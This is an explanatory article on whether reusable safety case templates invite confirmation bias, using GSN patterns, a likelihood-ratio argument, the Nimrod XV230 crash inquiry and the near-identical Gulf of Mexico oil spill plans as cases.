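# Do reusable safety case templates invite confirmation rather than scrutiny?

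## What a safety case is and how a template could weaken it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The organization that builds or runs a hazardous system, such as a reactor or a railway, writes the case, and a regulator or customer reads it before letting the system operate. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, and new defense, nuclear power and rail systems in Britain now need a safety case to win approval. Engineers also use the wider term "assurance case", which covers safety, security, reliability and other properties. Researchers have recently begun to draft safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

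Safety cases are expensive to write, and much of the reasoning recurs from one system to the next, so engineers reuse it. Supporters expect reuse to spread good arguments. Critics fear that engineers will fill in a form instead of searching for danger. They are worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and read evidence so that it supports what one already believes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call this a natural concern with any assurance case, since the people writing one are building a case in the system's favor. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and reports that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. If that is right, templates did not create the problem, and the open question is whether they make it worse.

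### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is the tests, analyses or records the author relies on. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim.

Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Patterns*, give a deliberately simplified example. The top claim is that a control system is safe. The argument is that the system is safe if its builders have dealt with every hazard they identified and have developed the software with a rigor that matches those hazards. The hazard part of the argument is divided into three smaller claims: the builders have eliminated one hazard, a second will occur with a probability below one in a million per year, and a third below one in a thousand per year. The supporting evidence includes formal verification (a mathematical proof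 that software meets its specification) and fault tree analysis (a calculation of which combinations of component failures would cause a hazard, and how likely they are).

The fault tree in such a case may contain an arithmetic mistake or describe an older version of the hardware. Even if every number is correct, the system may still be dangerous, because the argument covers only the "identified" hazards and there may be a fourth that nobody thought of.

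Kelly and McDermid draw their example in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common way of diagramming safety cases that researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s. Rectangles hold the claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold the strategies, which explain how a goal is supported by the goals beneath it, and circles refer to the evidence. The diagram makes an argument easier to follow and therefore easier to challenge, but the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) points out that it does not make the argument true.

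### Patterns and templates

A pattern is a reusable fragment of argument that an author can build into different safety cases. One of Kelly and McDermid's patterns starts from the goal "{System X} is Safe" and supports it with the argument that each safety-related "{Function Y}" of the system is safe. It also includes the claim that the functions either do not interact or interact harmlessly. The author replaces the words in curly brackets and copies the branch once for each function. The pattern supplies only this one step of reasoning and leaves the rest to the author, who must still work out why each function is safe and find evidence for it. Kelly and McDermid intended this, and said they did not want to define whole reusable safety cases.

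A template is much closer to what they declined to write. It is a nearly complete safety case or plan, with blanks for the details of a particular system. In *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, Wassyng, Singh and colleagues describe a structure that engineers can settle before development starts, with the full argument and examples of the evidence already in place. They would use separate templates for infusion pumps and radiation treatment machines, for example. The distinction has carried over into AI, where Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, treat a template as the complete blueprint and a pattern as a modular piece.

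Since 2021, the GSN standard has also used "template" for something smaller, a repeated part of a diagram that the author draws once and fills in from a table. In the standard's example, one row of the table pairs brake control software with the hazard of a runway overrun, and another pairs fuel control software with fuel starvation. This kind of template saves drawing but doesn't settle in advance what the whole case will argue, so it raises less concern about confirmation.

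### Three routes from reuse to confirmation

Reusing a template could favor confirmation by influencing what evidence the author looks for, carrying over assumptions from the old text, or influencing what the reviewer pays attention to. These are worth considering separately because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

**The conclusion comes before the work.** This is partly true of any safety case, since the author normally writes the top claim first and then looks for support. Official definitions can encourage the habit. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) contrasts two of them. The UK Military Aviation Authority's definition requires a compelling case that an air system is safe, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation's requires a description of the hazards and the measures against them, but not a favorable verdict. Charles Haddon-Cave,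 who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, warned users of GSN and similar methods against "assuming the conclusion". A template goes further, because its designer also fixes the smaller claims and the kinds of evidence before anyone has examined the system. An engineer filling in a blank marked "evidence that the hazard is controlled" will look for supporting evidence.

A template could also include places to record challenges to its claims. The maintainers of GSN had Haddon-Cave's criticism in mind when they added symbols for a challenge to a claim and for a claim that a challenge has defeated, as they explain in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021). Each template's designer decides whether to include such places.

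**Reuse can carry old assumptions into a new system.** Kelly and McDermid saw this happen when arguments were cut and pasted between projects. The new setting differed slightly, a critical assumption no longer held, and a faulty argument could spread because nobody tracked where it had come from. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a team reuses evidence to show that its test oracle is sound. The oracle decides whether the system gave the right answer on each test. The team validated it extensively against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without further information, this evidence has no value, because the old validation would have turned out equally well whether or not the oracle is sound for the changed requirements.

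The usual defense is to have whoever writes a pattern document where it does and does not apply, which the GSN standard expects for every pattern. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) observes that the assumptions behind a single step of argument are easier to state than those behind a larger fragment, and that guidance on GSN patterns therefore takes the form of critical questions for the user to consider. A template covers nearly the whole case, so its assumptions are probably even harder to state.

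**A familiar format can make reviewers less critical.** The GSN standard divides review into stages. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then checks that it is coherent and includes everything needed to understand it, and only then tries to defeat it. With a good template, most of the early stages are finished before the case arrives. A conscientious reviewer could spend the saved time on criticism, but a tired one could mistake ease of reading for quality. Omissions are the hardest flaws to catch because, as the standard notes, a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice them. If fifty cases share a template, they are likely to share its omissions, and reviewers who keep seeing the same gap may come to think it is normal.

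Wassyng and colleagues make a respectable argument for giving safety cases a common structure. If every case has its own structure, they argue, developers and regulators will find it extremely difficult to build experience in spotting flaws, particularly at an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which evaluates thousands of submissions a year. This argument and the one against templates both rest on plausible guesses about how reviewers behave, without measurements of actual reviewers.

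### A test for a completed template

A completed template is informative only if it would have looked different had the system been unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby state the general rule, which is that evidence must do more than agree with a claim: it must help to tell the claim from its negation. The mathematics goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Count a template as "completed" when its author has filled every blank and its reviewer has let it through. Then

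posterior odds = prior odds × P(completed | safe) / P(completed | unsafe)

The prior odds are the reader's odds that the system is safe before seeing the document, and the posterior odds are the reader's odds afterwards. P(completed | safe) is the probability that a safe system ends up with a completed template, and P(completed | unsafe) is the same probability for an unsafe system. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the reader has learned nothing from the document about whether the system is safe.

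Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader is 80% confident a system is safe before seeing its completed form, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that the form is completed for 98% of safe systems. If it is also completed for 90% of unsafe systems, the ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. The odds rise from 4 to about 4.36, and confidence from 80% to about 81%. If it is completed for only 10% of unsafe systems, the ratio is 9.8, the odds rise to about 39, and confidence reaches about 98%. Here are the same numbers applied to 1,000 systems, of which 800 are safe.

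| | 90% of unsafe systems complete the form | 10% of unsafe systems complete the form |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems with a completed form | 784 | 784 |
| Unsafe systems with a completed form | 180 | 20 |
| Share of completed forms that belong to safe systems | 81% | 98% |
| Systems that fail to complete the form | 36 | 196 |

The completed documents in the two columns could be identical, but they differ in how hard they would have been to produce for a dangerous system. A reader cannot learn that from the finished documents alone. Similarly, a final confidence of 81% is weak support for a safety case if confidence was already 80% at the start. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that confidence may be high after the evidence only because it was high before, so an assessor should look at the change.

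All three routes raise P(completed | unsafe), the probability that a template gets completed when the system is unsafe. An author who searches only for support will usually find some, even for an unsafe system. Evidence carried over from an earlier version is available whatever the new version is like, and a complacent reviewer approves forms that should have been sent back. But a template can also lower this probability. If a blank accepts only a test result above a threshold fixed in advance, many unsafe systems will fail to meet it. Using a template therefore doesn't by itself make a safety case strong or weak evidence of safety.

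Length is a poor guide to that value. Barrett and colleagues set out how much a second piece of evidence, E2, adds to a first, E1, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E2 and E1) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

E2 adds a lot of support for the claim when it would be surprising given E1 alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true. If an author fills in all twelve boxes of a form from one test campaign, a reader can predict the other eleven from the first, so they add almost nothing.

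In the bottom row of the table, the form stops only 20 of the 200 unsafe systems in the left-hand column, compared with 180 in the right-hand column. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group argues in its guidance that an assurance case that cannot establish its top claim is still successful, because people learn from it that the system is not yet known to be safe. An organization loses that information if it treats every incomplete form as a paperwork failure to be fixed with more paperwork.

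Precise figures are rarely available in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and prefer judgments such as low, medium and high. Practitioners are even warier. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners took a negative view of numerical methods for assessing confidence, and one took a positive view. An engineer can apply the test without numbers by asking what a page of the case would have contained if the system had been unsafe.

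### What accidents can and cannot show

Most of the detailed evidence about bad safety cases comes from accident inquiries, which examine failures. After a disaster, investigators may find a formulaic safety case and blame it, perhaps correctly. But a plant that runs for thirty years without hurting anyone doesn't get a public inquiry, and its safety case may be just as formulaic. If nine in ten systems had used a template both among those that failed and among those that didn't, knowing that a system used one would not help us predict whether it would fail.

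Comparing accident rates between industries does not solve this problem. Wilkinson, in *"The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation": A review*, discusses a much-noticed statement by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any form of regulation, and governments tend to require safety cases where the hazards are large. The high accident rate could therefore be a reason for the safety cases as easily as a result of them. A good inquiry can trace how a particular document came to be wrong and whether the error came from the reused text. This can show that a template can weaken a safety case in a particular way, but not how often that happens.

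Habli and colleagues argue that the useful question about safety cases is whether they do better than the alternatives, and where, when and how. For a template, the alternative is a safety case written without one, by people with the same deadlines and the same hopes for the system. Those people are also likely to reuse old arguments. Kelly and McDermid found that informal reuse was already common, and Wassyng and colleagues expect developers without templates to keep borrowing from old cases, often inappropriately and without fully understanding the argument they borrow. Blaming the template would require showing that unsafe systems are approved more often with it than without it, and direct evidence on that is scarce. Habli and colleagues point to a lack of public safety cases and control studies, and add that very little reuse of patterns has been reported, mainly because so few people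 publish their experiences.

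## Nimrod XV230 and the railway inquiry before it

Two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London in October 1999, killing 31 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, had already done much to spread the safety case in Britain. The government made safety cases compulsory offshore after his inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where an explosion and fires killed 167 people in 1988. In its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, quotes Cullen's view that a safety case is how an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities".

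*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the criticisms of railway safety cases in Cullen's 2001 report. Operators wrote the safety cases mainly to comply with the regulations, included a good deal of unnecessary detail, and too often relied on outside consultants to do the writing. An Assistant Chief Inspector of Railways told the inquiry from personal experience that using consultants was "completely ineffective", because the process works only if a company does it in-house and involves everyone. Some senior executives said they had been surprised by how much their employees had to contribute.

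The auditors did not make up for this. Major Holden, a safety consultant and former Inspector of Railways, said that audits had "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. He put this down partly to a lack of skill and partly to a belief that an audit need only establish whether the company was complying with its accepted safety case. Auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate, so a company that followed a bad one would still pass.

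Cullen relied on experienced witnesses rather than a count of safety cases, and the criticisms concern compliance and authorship more than reused text. These criticisms were in print by the end of 2001. Work on a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, had begun in April of that year.

### How the Nimrod safety case was made

The Nimrod was a military derivative of the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, including types that had been flying for decades. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry report as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

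That report is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), in which Haddon-Cave names the organizations and individuals he held responsible. According to its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, three organizations shared the work. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, wrote the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) group that looked after the fleet, was the customer and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

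The danger they needed to find was a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees, which ran close to the fuel system in a compartment low in the fuselage. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra cooling system to it in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refueling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave found design flaws at all three stages.

BAE Systems listed the risk of a fire from this duct as Hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. It left the hazard "Open", meaning unresolved, and "Unclassified", meaning not assigned a level of risk. When BAE Systems handed over its work, 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified. Many of these entries carried only a vague recommendation for further work.

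Haddon-Cave concluded that at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the task was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. The customer accepted the safety case, as he later described it, "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The MOD team had put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision and had not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the crucial meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

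The MOD team then reviewed the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, acknowledged at the coroner's inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes and could have identified the fault. He also said that having fuel couplings and a hot air pipe in the same compartment was a "fundamental design flaw", Army Technology reported. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a section of the hot-air ducting ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

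The finished document was also wrong about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority goes through the errors in its manual, and the main ones are these:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot duct is in use only during engine start | The duct was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
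| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover some sections at all |
| A leak from a fuel coupling is "improbable", about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |
| No hazard from fuel leaving the tank's blow-off valve, just forward of the compartment | Fuel had already escaped from this valve during refueling, run back along the fuselage and seeped in again |

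Anyone with the maintenance records could have checked the leak rate with simple arithmetic. If couplings leak once in a million flying hours, a fleet needs 30 million flying hours to produce 30 leaks. To fly that much in a year, the RAF would have needed more than 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night. The gap narrows if the figure was meant to apply to each coupling separately, since an aircraft has many couplings, but the Military Aviation Authority still considers the estimate far too optimistic.

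### The fire

On 2 September 2006, XV230 refueled from a tanker over southern Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013) describes what followed in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of finishing refueling, the crew had a fire warning and a warning of smoke or hydraulic mist. The cabin lost pressure within a minute, and within two minutes a crew member reported flames on the starboard side. The pilots turned for Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The crew had no way of reaching the fire, which was in a compartment listed in the safety case as having a suppression system.

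Most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the investigators had to work from photographs and recovered recordings. The RAF's Board of Inquiry and Haddon-Cave agreed that the hot duct had ignited the fuel. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed from the blow-off valve during refueling, with a leaking coupling as the next most likely source. If it did overflow, both the valve and the duct were working as designed, and a mechanic looking for broken parts would have found none. Finding the danger required an analysis of the design, which the safety case was meant to provide. This is why Haddon-Cave could write that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

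### Twelve shortcomings and seven traps

Haddon-Cave used the term "paper safety" for the wider problem of organizations declaring systems safe in documents without having tested whether they were. He listed twelve shortcomings that applied to "a significant proportion" of the MOD's safety cases (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

Haddon-Cave found that safety cases were too long, used obscure language, cost far more than the risks justified, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He suspected that some of the length was there to justify invoices. He also found that the MOD routinely outsourced safety cases to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, while the people who flew and maintained it contributed little or nothing. Safety cases for older aircraft often relied on decades of design paperwork and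 described the aircraft as designed, ignoring wear and deterioration. Once finished, safety cases tended to go unused. The Nimrod's was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, and operators at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, did not know it existed.

The remaining three are the most relevant to templates. Haddon-Cave wrote that authors produced safety cases only for compliance, in a "repetitive, mechanical format" that amounted to a secretarial exercise. At some consultancies, secretaries had prepared them. Auditors tended to examine how a safety case had been produced rather than its substance, the same fault that Holden had described on the railways. Safety cases were also self-fulfilling prophecies, because their authors argued that the aircraft was safe when they should have asked how it might be unsafe.

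Any one of these faults can occur without the others. An engineer can write an original, carefully worded argument that is still one-sided, or fill in a repetitive form after a hard search for hazards. The combination is more dangerous because, when auditors check only procedure, a one-sided argument in a familiar format may pass through the whole system without being read by anyone whose job is to doubt it.

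Haddon-Cave was wary of GSN diagrams for a similar reason. He said in 2017 that an author who starts from the goal that the system is safe must take care that "logic drives the answer, not vice-versa". He mistakenly described this as the top goal of a "fault-tree analysis", but the comparison is useful. A fault tree has an accident or failure at the top and its possible causes below, while a GSN diagram usually has safety at the top and reasons to believe in it below. Thousands of engineers fill in both kinds of standard diagram, but they look for problems when they use a fault tree and for reassurance when they use GSN. So a standard format need not favor confirmation, and much depends on what its designer puts in the top box.

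Haddon-Cave also complained about the size of GSN drawings. He had seen some that were yards long, and thought that people found false comfort in their complexity.

Tim Kelly of the University of York had published his own list of seven traps in January 2008, in the article *Are Safety Cases Working?* Kelly is one of the two people who proposed safety case patterns, so he was not opposed to reuse itself. Haddon-Cave recommended the article, and the Military Aviation Authority summarizes the traps.

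An "apologetic safety case" is written too late to change the design, so its author explains away the defects: "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..." The Nimrod's came some thirty years later than most. In the "document-centric view", the aim is to produce a document. An "approximation to the truth" leaves out awkward details. Kelly's example is a box in a diagram containing the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with only a reference to the hazard log as support, when the true position is more complicated. A reader who followed such a reference for the Nimrod would have found that two-fifths of the hazards were still open.

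Kelly's fourth trap, the "prescriptive safety case", concerns templates. An author can work through a safety standard clause by clause and forget the need to convince anyone that this particular system is safe, or can pile up impressive-looking detail that doesn't form an argument. Safety cases can also become routine through reuse and over-familiarity. Kelly advised organizations to worry when every safety case in a field begins to look the same, and advised reviewers to ask whether the authors had forced the issues into a previously accepted structure.

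Wassyng and colleagues expect nearly the opposite, that a common structure will help reviewers see flaws. Separating layout from content makes the two views easier to reconcile. Shared headings may make fifty safety cases convenient to compare. But if all fifty also list the same hazards, the same mitigations and the same probability of a leak, that suggests their writers relied on each other's documents instead of examining their own aircraft.

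The last three traps concern what happens to the document afterwards. "Shelf-ware" is a safety case that nobody consults after its acceptance. An "imbalance of skills" arises when an industry trains people to write safety cases but not to criticize them. The "illusion of pictures" arises when colorful, hyperlinked diagrams give both authors and readers too much confidence. The imbalance seems to matter most for a reused argument. A template can help authors write a fluent safety case whose reasoning they could not have worked out themselves, but it does not help the customer criticize that reasoning.

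### How much of this was the format?

Leveson and others have since cited the Nimrod as evidence against safety cases in general, but it is weaker evidence against templates than Haddon-Cave's rhetoric suggests. His remark about a repetitive, mechanical format describes the MOD's safety cases as a group. When he summarized what had gone wrong on the Nimrod, he blamed poor planning, rushed work, factual errors, unresolved hazards and people who signed without reading, but not text copied from another aircraft. He did say that the work had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise", which he attributed to the people involved already believing that the aircraft was safe.

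The form worked in one respect, because it had a place to record unresolved hazards and BAE Systems used it for H73 and many others. Counting the open entries would have given an obvious warning, but the MOD and QinetiQ accepted the safety case anyway. Acceptance did not depend on what was entered in the form, so an unsafe aircraft was about as likely as a safe one to have its safety case accepted, a likelihood ratio of about one. A safety case written from scratch would have given no more protection against customers who didn't read it.

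The third phase fits the worry about templates better. The MOD team had to rate each open hazard on a list, and "Tolerable" completed the entry for H73 even though it was wrong. A false entry may be worse than a blank one, since it removes the reason to keep looking. The Military Aviation Authority makes this point about the imaginary fire suppression system, which appeared to offer a strong last line of defense and so could discourage people from thinking harder about the fire. But it is hard to imagine a hazard log without a box for a risk rating.

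The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" probably did more damage. It rested on thirty years of successful flying, which is real evidence, but most of that experience came from what was effectively a different aircraft. The cooling system that kept the duct hot in flight dated from about 1979 and the permanent refueling equipment from about 1989, and the RAF began to use the fleet heavily only in the late 1990s. The dangerous combination therefore had a much shorter record, and its parts were aging. The RAF had also already lost three Nimrods to other causes, one of them after a fire that the crew could not put out. People kept relying on an old assumption after the conditions that justified it had changed. The same thing happens when engineers paste an argument from one project into another, although here the reused argument was a belief people held rather than text they copied.

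Outsourcing also contributed. BAE Systems was in the awkward position of examining design decisions made by its predecessor companies. It also worked without the people at Kinloss, and the Military Aviation Authority believes that operators would have caught the mistake about when the duct was in use. Haddon-Cave has described the safety case as "entirely outsourced", though by his own account the MOD carried out the last phase. The MOD's in-house team called the fatal hazard tolerable. In-house work gives the authors access to people who know the aircraft, but those people may believe in it as firmly as the contractor does.

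The finding about non-disclosure is the most serious one against BAE Systems, and the company's public response was mixed. The day after publication, its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologized unreservedly. That is narrower than admitting it had misled the customer. The company had also told reporters that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Two weeks later its chairman, Dick Olver, dismissed the review's conclusions when an audience member asked about them at a public lecture, according to *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) by the Campaign Against Arms Trade, an opponent of the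 company.

Even if Haddon-Cave is right that BAE Systems deliberately concealed the gaps, it did so at meetings. The reports included the open and unclassified hazards. Such concealment works only on a customer who relies on the presentation, and a long, tedious report makes that more likely because it gives everyone a reason to prefer the slides.

*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the thirteenth chapter of Haddon-Cave's report, examines why the MOD team was so inattentive. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported the MOD's in-service equipment, had a target of cutting its output costs by 20% in five years. It went through repeated reorganizations while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the Nimrod. An airworthiness review had warned in 1998 about low staffing and declining experience, but officials dismissed it as "uninformed, crew-room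 level, emotive comment". Baber told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" when the MOD removed a layer of senior oversight above him. Haddon-Cave called these pressures a significant causal factor in the loss and said they partly explained the failures of individuals but did not excuse them.

The loss of XV230 had so many causes that it is hard to tell how much the safety case contributed. Haddon-Cave held that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft, but also that XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006 if its replacement had not been late. A comparison with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is more helpful. In a 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave listed twelve parallels between the organizational causes of the two accidents, including budget cuts, reliance on contractors, engineering by PowerPoint and optimism bred by past success. The format of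 a safety case is not among them. NASA did not run the shuttle under a British-style safety case, so an organization can evidently convince itself that a system is safe without filling in a template.

The format looks like a minor cause of this accident. It made unfinished work look finished and gave the MOD team an easy way to close a hazard it had not understood. But the same people, under the same pressure and equally confident in the aircraft, would probably have accepted a bad safety case in any layout. A stricter template might have helped. If the MOD had refused any safety case with an open hazard that could destroy the aircraft, H73 would have stopped the handover. If it had also required leak rates from the maintenance records and a signature from someone who flew the Nimrod, the errors about leaks and the duct would have been much harder to make. The MOD team could still have marked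 H73 "Tolerable" to avoid leaving it open, but that would have contradicted the leak figures in its own document.

### Risk Cases, and what the Ministry did next

Haddon-Cave has called safety cases "invaluable tools in modern risk management", and his 2009 recommendations were meant to fix them rather than abolish them. He proposed that the MOD rename them "Risk Cases" to make clear that they are for managing risk, not for assuming safety. Under his proposals, each aircraft type would have a single Risk Case, with a single risk register behind it, which the regulator would own. The regulator and the armed services would write the Risk Cases themselves instead of paying industry to do so, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

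Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. Most of these deal with length and readability. "Home-grown" is the main exception, and it would have done the most to reduce the factual errors in the Nimrod safety case. None of the six requires anybody to argue against the safety case, so a short, clear, locally written one can still be a self-fulfilling prophecy. To prevent that, he looked to an independent regulator and a "questioning culture" in which people keep asking "What if?" and "Can you prove it?"

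He also took up advice from Kelly and from John McDermid, Kelly's colleague at York. They thought it counterproductive, for an old aircraft, to reconstruct the safety case that its designers should have written. They advised looking for hazards, checking whether the controls are adequate and saying where they are not. The top-level claim should be that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". This would have changed the task on the Nimrod considerably, because leaving 40% of hazards open plainly contradicts a claim that the risks are under control.

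The Ministry of Defence had already stopped refueling the Nimrod in the air when the review came out, and it apologized on publication. In December 2009 it accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, as Haddon-Cave noted in his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). The new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, opened in April 2010 and issued its regulations in August 2011. Outside defence, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide to safety cases includes an appendix for inspectors on the Nimrod shortcomings and traps.

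Not all of the new approach survived. The name "Risk Case" did not catch on, and the Ministry of Defence still uses "Safety Case" in its procedures. Haddon-Cave had proposed making the regulator responsible for the safety case, but the operator is responsible for it.

Safety case practice changed more slowly than the regulations. The Military Aviation Authority acknowledges in its manual that aircraft safety cases have too often been just a store of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Its auditors found that people across the MOD had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially when buying new aircraft. The outside researchers it commissioned to study the problem reported in October 2016, seven years after the review.

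Its manual now contains a standard framework of its own, with questions for each stage of an aircraft's life. Some require the people responsible to describe the controls they judge to be weak, explain why they accept them, and say how far reports from service have "endorsed or challenged" their assessment. An author could answer these with boilerplate too, but that would take more effort than leaving a hazard open. The manual also includes a worked example of a safety argument in diagram form, with a caption stating that it is "not intended as a template".

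## Five oil companies, one spill response plan

Five oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico filed oil spill response plans that shared text. Four of the plans included an entry on walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. The Nimrod safety case was careless work, but nobody found that it had been copied from another aircraft's.

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped out of control from a well that the rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP. Eleven people died, the rig sank, and oil poured from the seabed for 87 days. On 15 June, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives questioned the heads of BP America, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell Oil. The full committee had asked all five companies the week before for their spill response plans. The subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, said the plans' covers were different colors but "the content is 90 percent identical". His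 remarks are in the hearing transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2013).

A response plan lists whom a company will call and what equipment it will send once oil has escaped. It doesn't argue that the drilling is safe, so these plans were not safety cases. Nor did they cause the blowout, which began with failures in the well, including its cement. But the plans did have to make a claim. In its instructions for the Gulf, *Regional and Subregional Oil Spill Response Plans* (2006), the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, told each company to write its plan to demonstrate that it was prepared for an effective response. A safety case for an offshore rig would need a similar claim, so how these companies supported theirs is relevant.

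### What the plans had in common

Some of the similarity came from the regulator. In its instructions, it encouraged companies to follow a numbered outline of 22 sections and ten appendices. It also encouraged each company to write one regional plan for all its Gulf facilities and to cite that plan when proposing new wells. In the same instructions, it warned companies against using the manuals of cleanup organizations as "a substitute for the individual organizing and planning necessary".

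The companies also shared a contractor, the Response Group, a Houston firm with about 35 employees, according to the Press Herald. Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, said in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010) that the firm had written all five plans and had itself described them as "cookie cutter". Two of the plans support his claim of authorship. Each page of BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) carries the Response Group's copyright notice, and the cover of ExxonMobil's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) says "Developed by" above the firm's address. The cover of Shell's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2010) credits the firm only with the graphics.

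The opening pages differ in the same way. BP and ExxonMobil use many of the same paragraphs with the company name changed, and each company says it is "dedicated to ensuring the safety" of its personnel and the public. Their plans differ in small details, such as how often aircraft will photograph the slick (at least daily for BP, as often as necessary for ExxonMobil) and which cleanup organizations to notify first. Both name the Response Group as the main source of forecasts of where the oil will drift. Shell's opening pages are mostly its own. They authorize staff to bypass their managers if that is the fastest way to alert senior management, and list Shell's response team by name. Markey didn't explain how he arrived at his figure of 90%, which probably fits BP and ExxonMobil better than Shell.

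The most worrying shared passage concerned how to stop a blowout on the seabed. BP's plan said that if nobody could control the source, the company would activate its response plan and "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation". Waxman read out ExxonMobil's version, which was the same apart from the name, and said that Chevron and ConocoPhillips had it too. The sentence could go into any company's plan because it contains no method for stopping a blowout. The regulator's outline asked companies only to "briefly describe" their general procedures for controlling the source of a spill.

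ExxonMobil had put more work of its own into dealing with journalists. Bart Stupak, who chaired the committee's investigations, counted 40 pages on the media in its plan, compared with nine on removing oil and five on protecting wildlife and other resources. The media pages included 13 draft press releases and an answer to any question about criminal charges, "This was clearly an accident", which the company had written before there was an event to investigate.

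### Walruses and a dead man's telephone number

Press reports differed on how many plans contained the most embarrassing errors. The Press Herald reported that four plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and three gave a telephone number for Peter Lutz, a University of Miami marine scientist who had died in 2005. *Lawmakers says oil company spill response plans have same flaws as BP's*, an Associated Press story published by Fox News, reported three plans with walruses and two with Lutz. The lower counts seem to leave out BP, since Markey had said that three companies besides BP mentioned walruses and two plans besides BP's listed Lutz.

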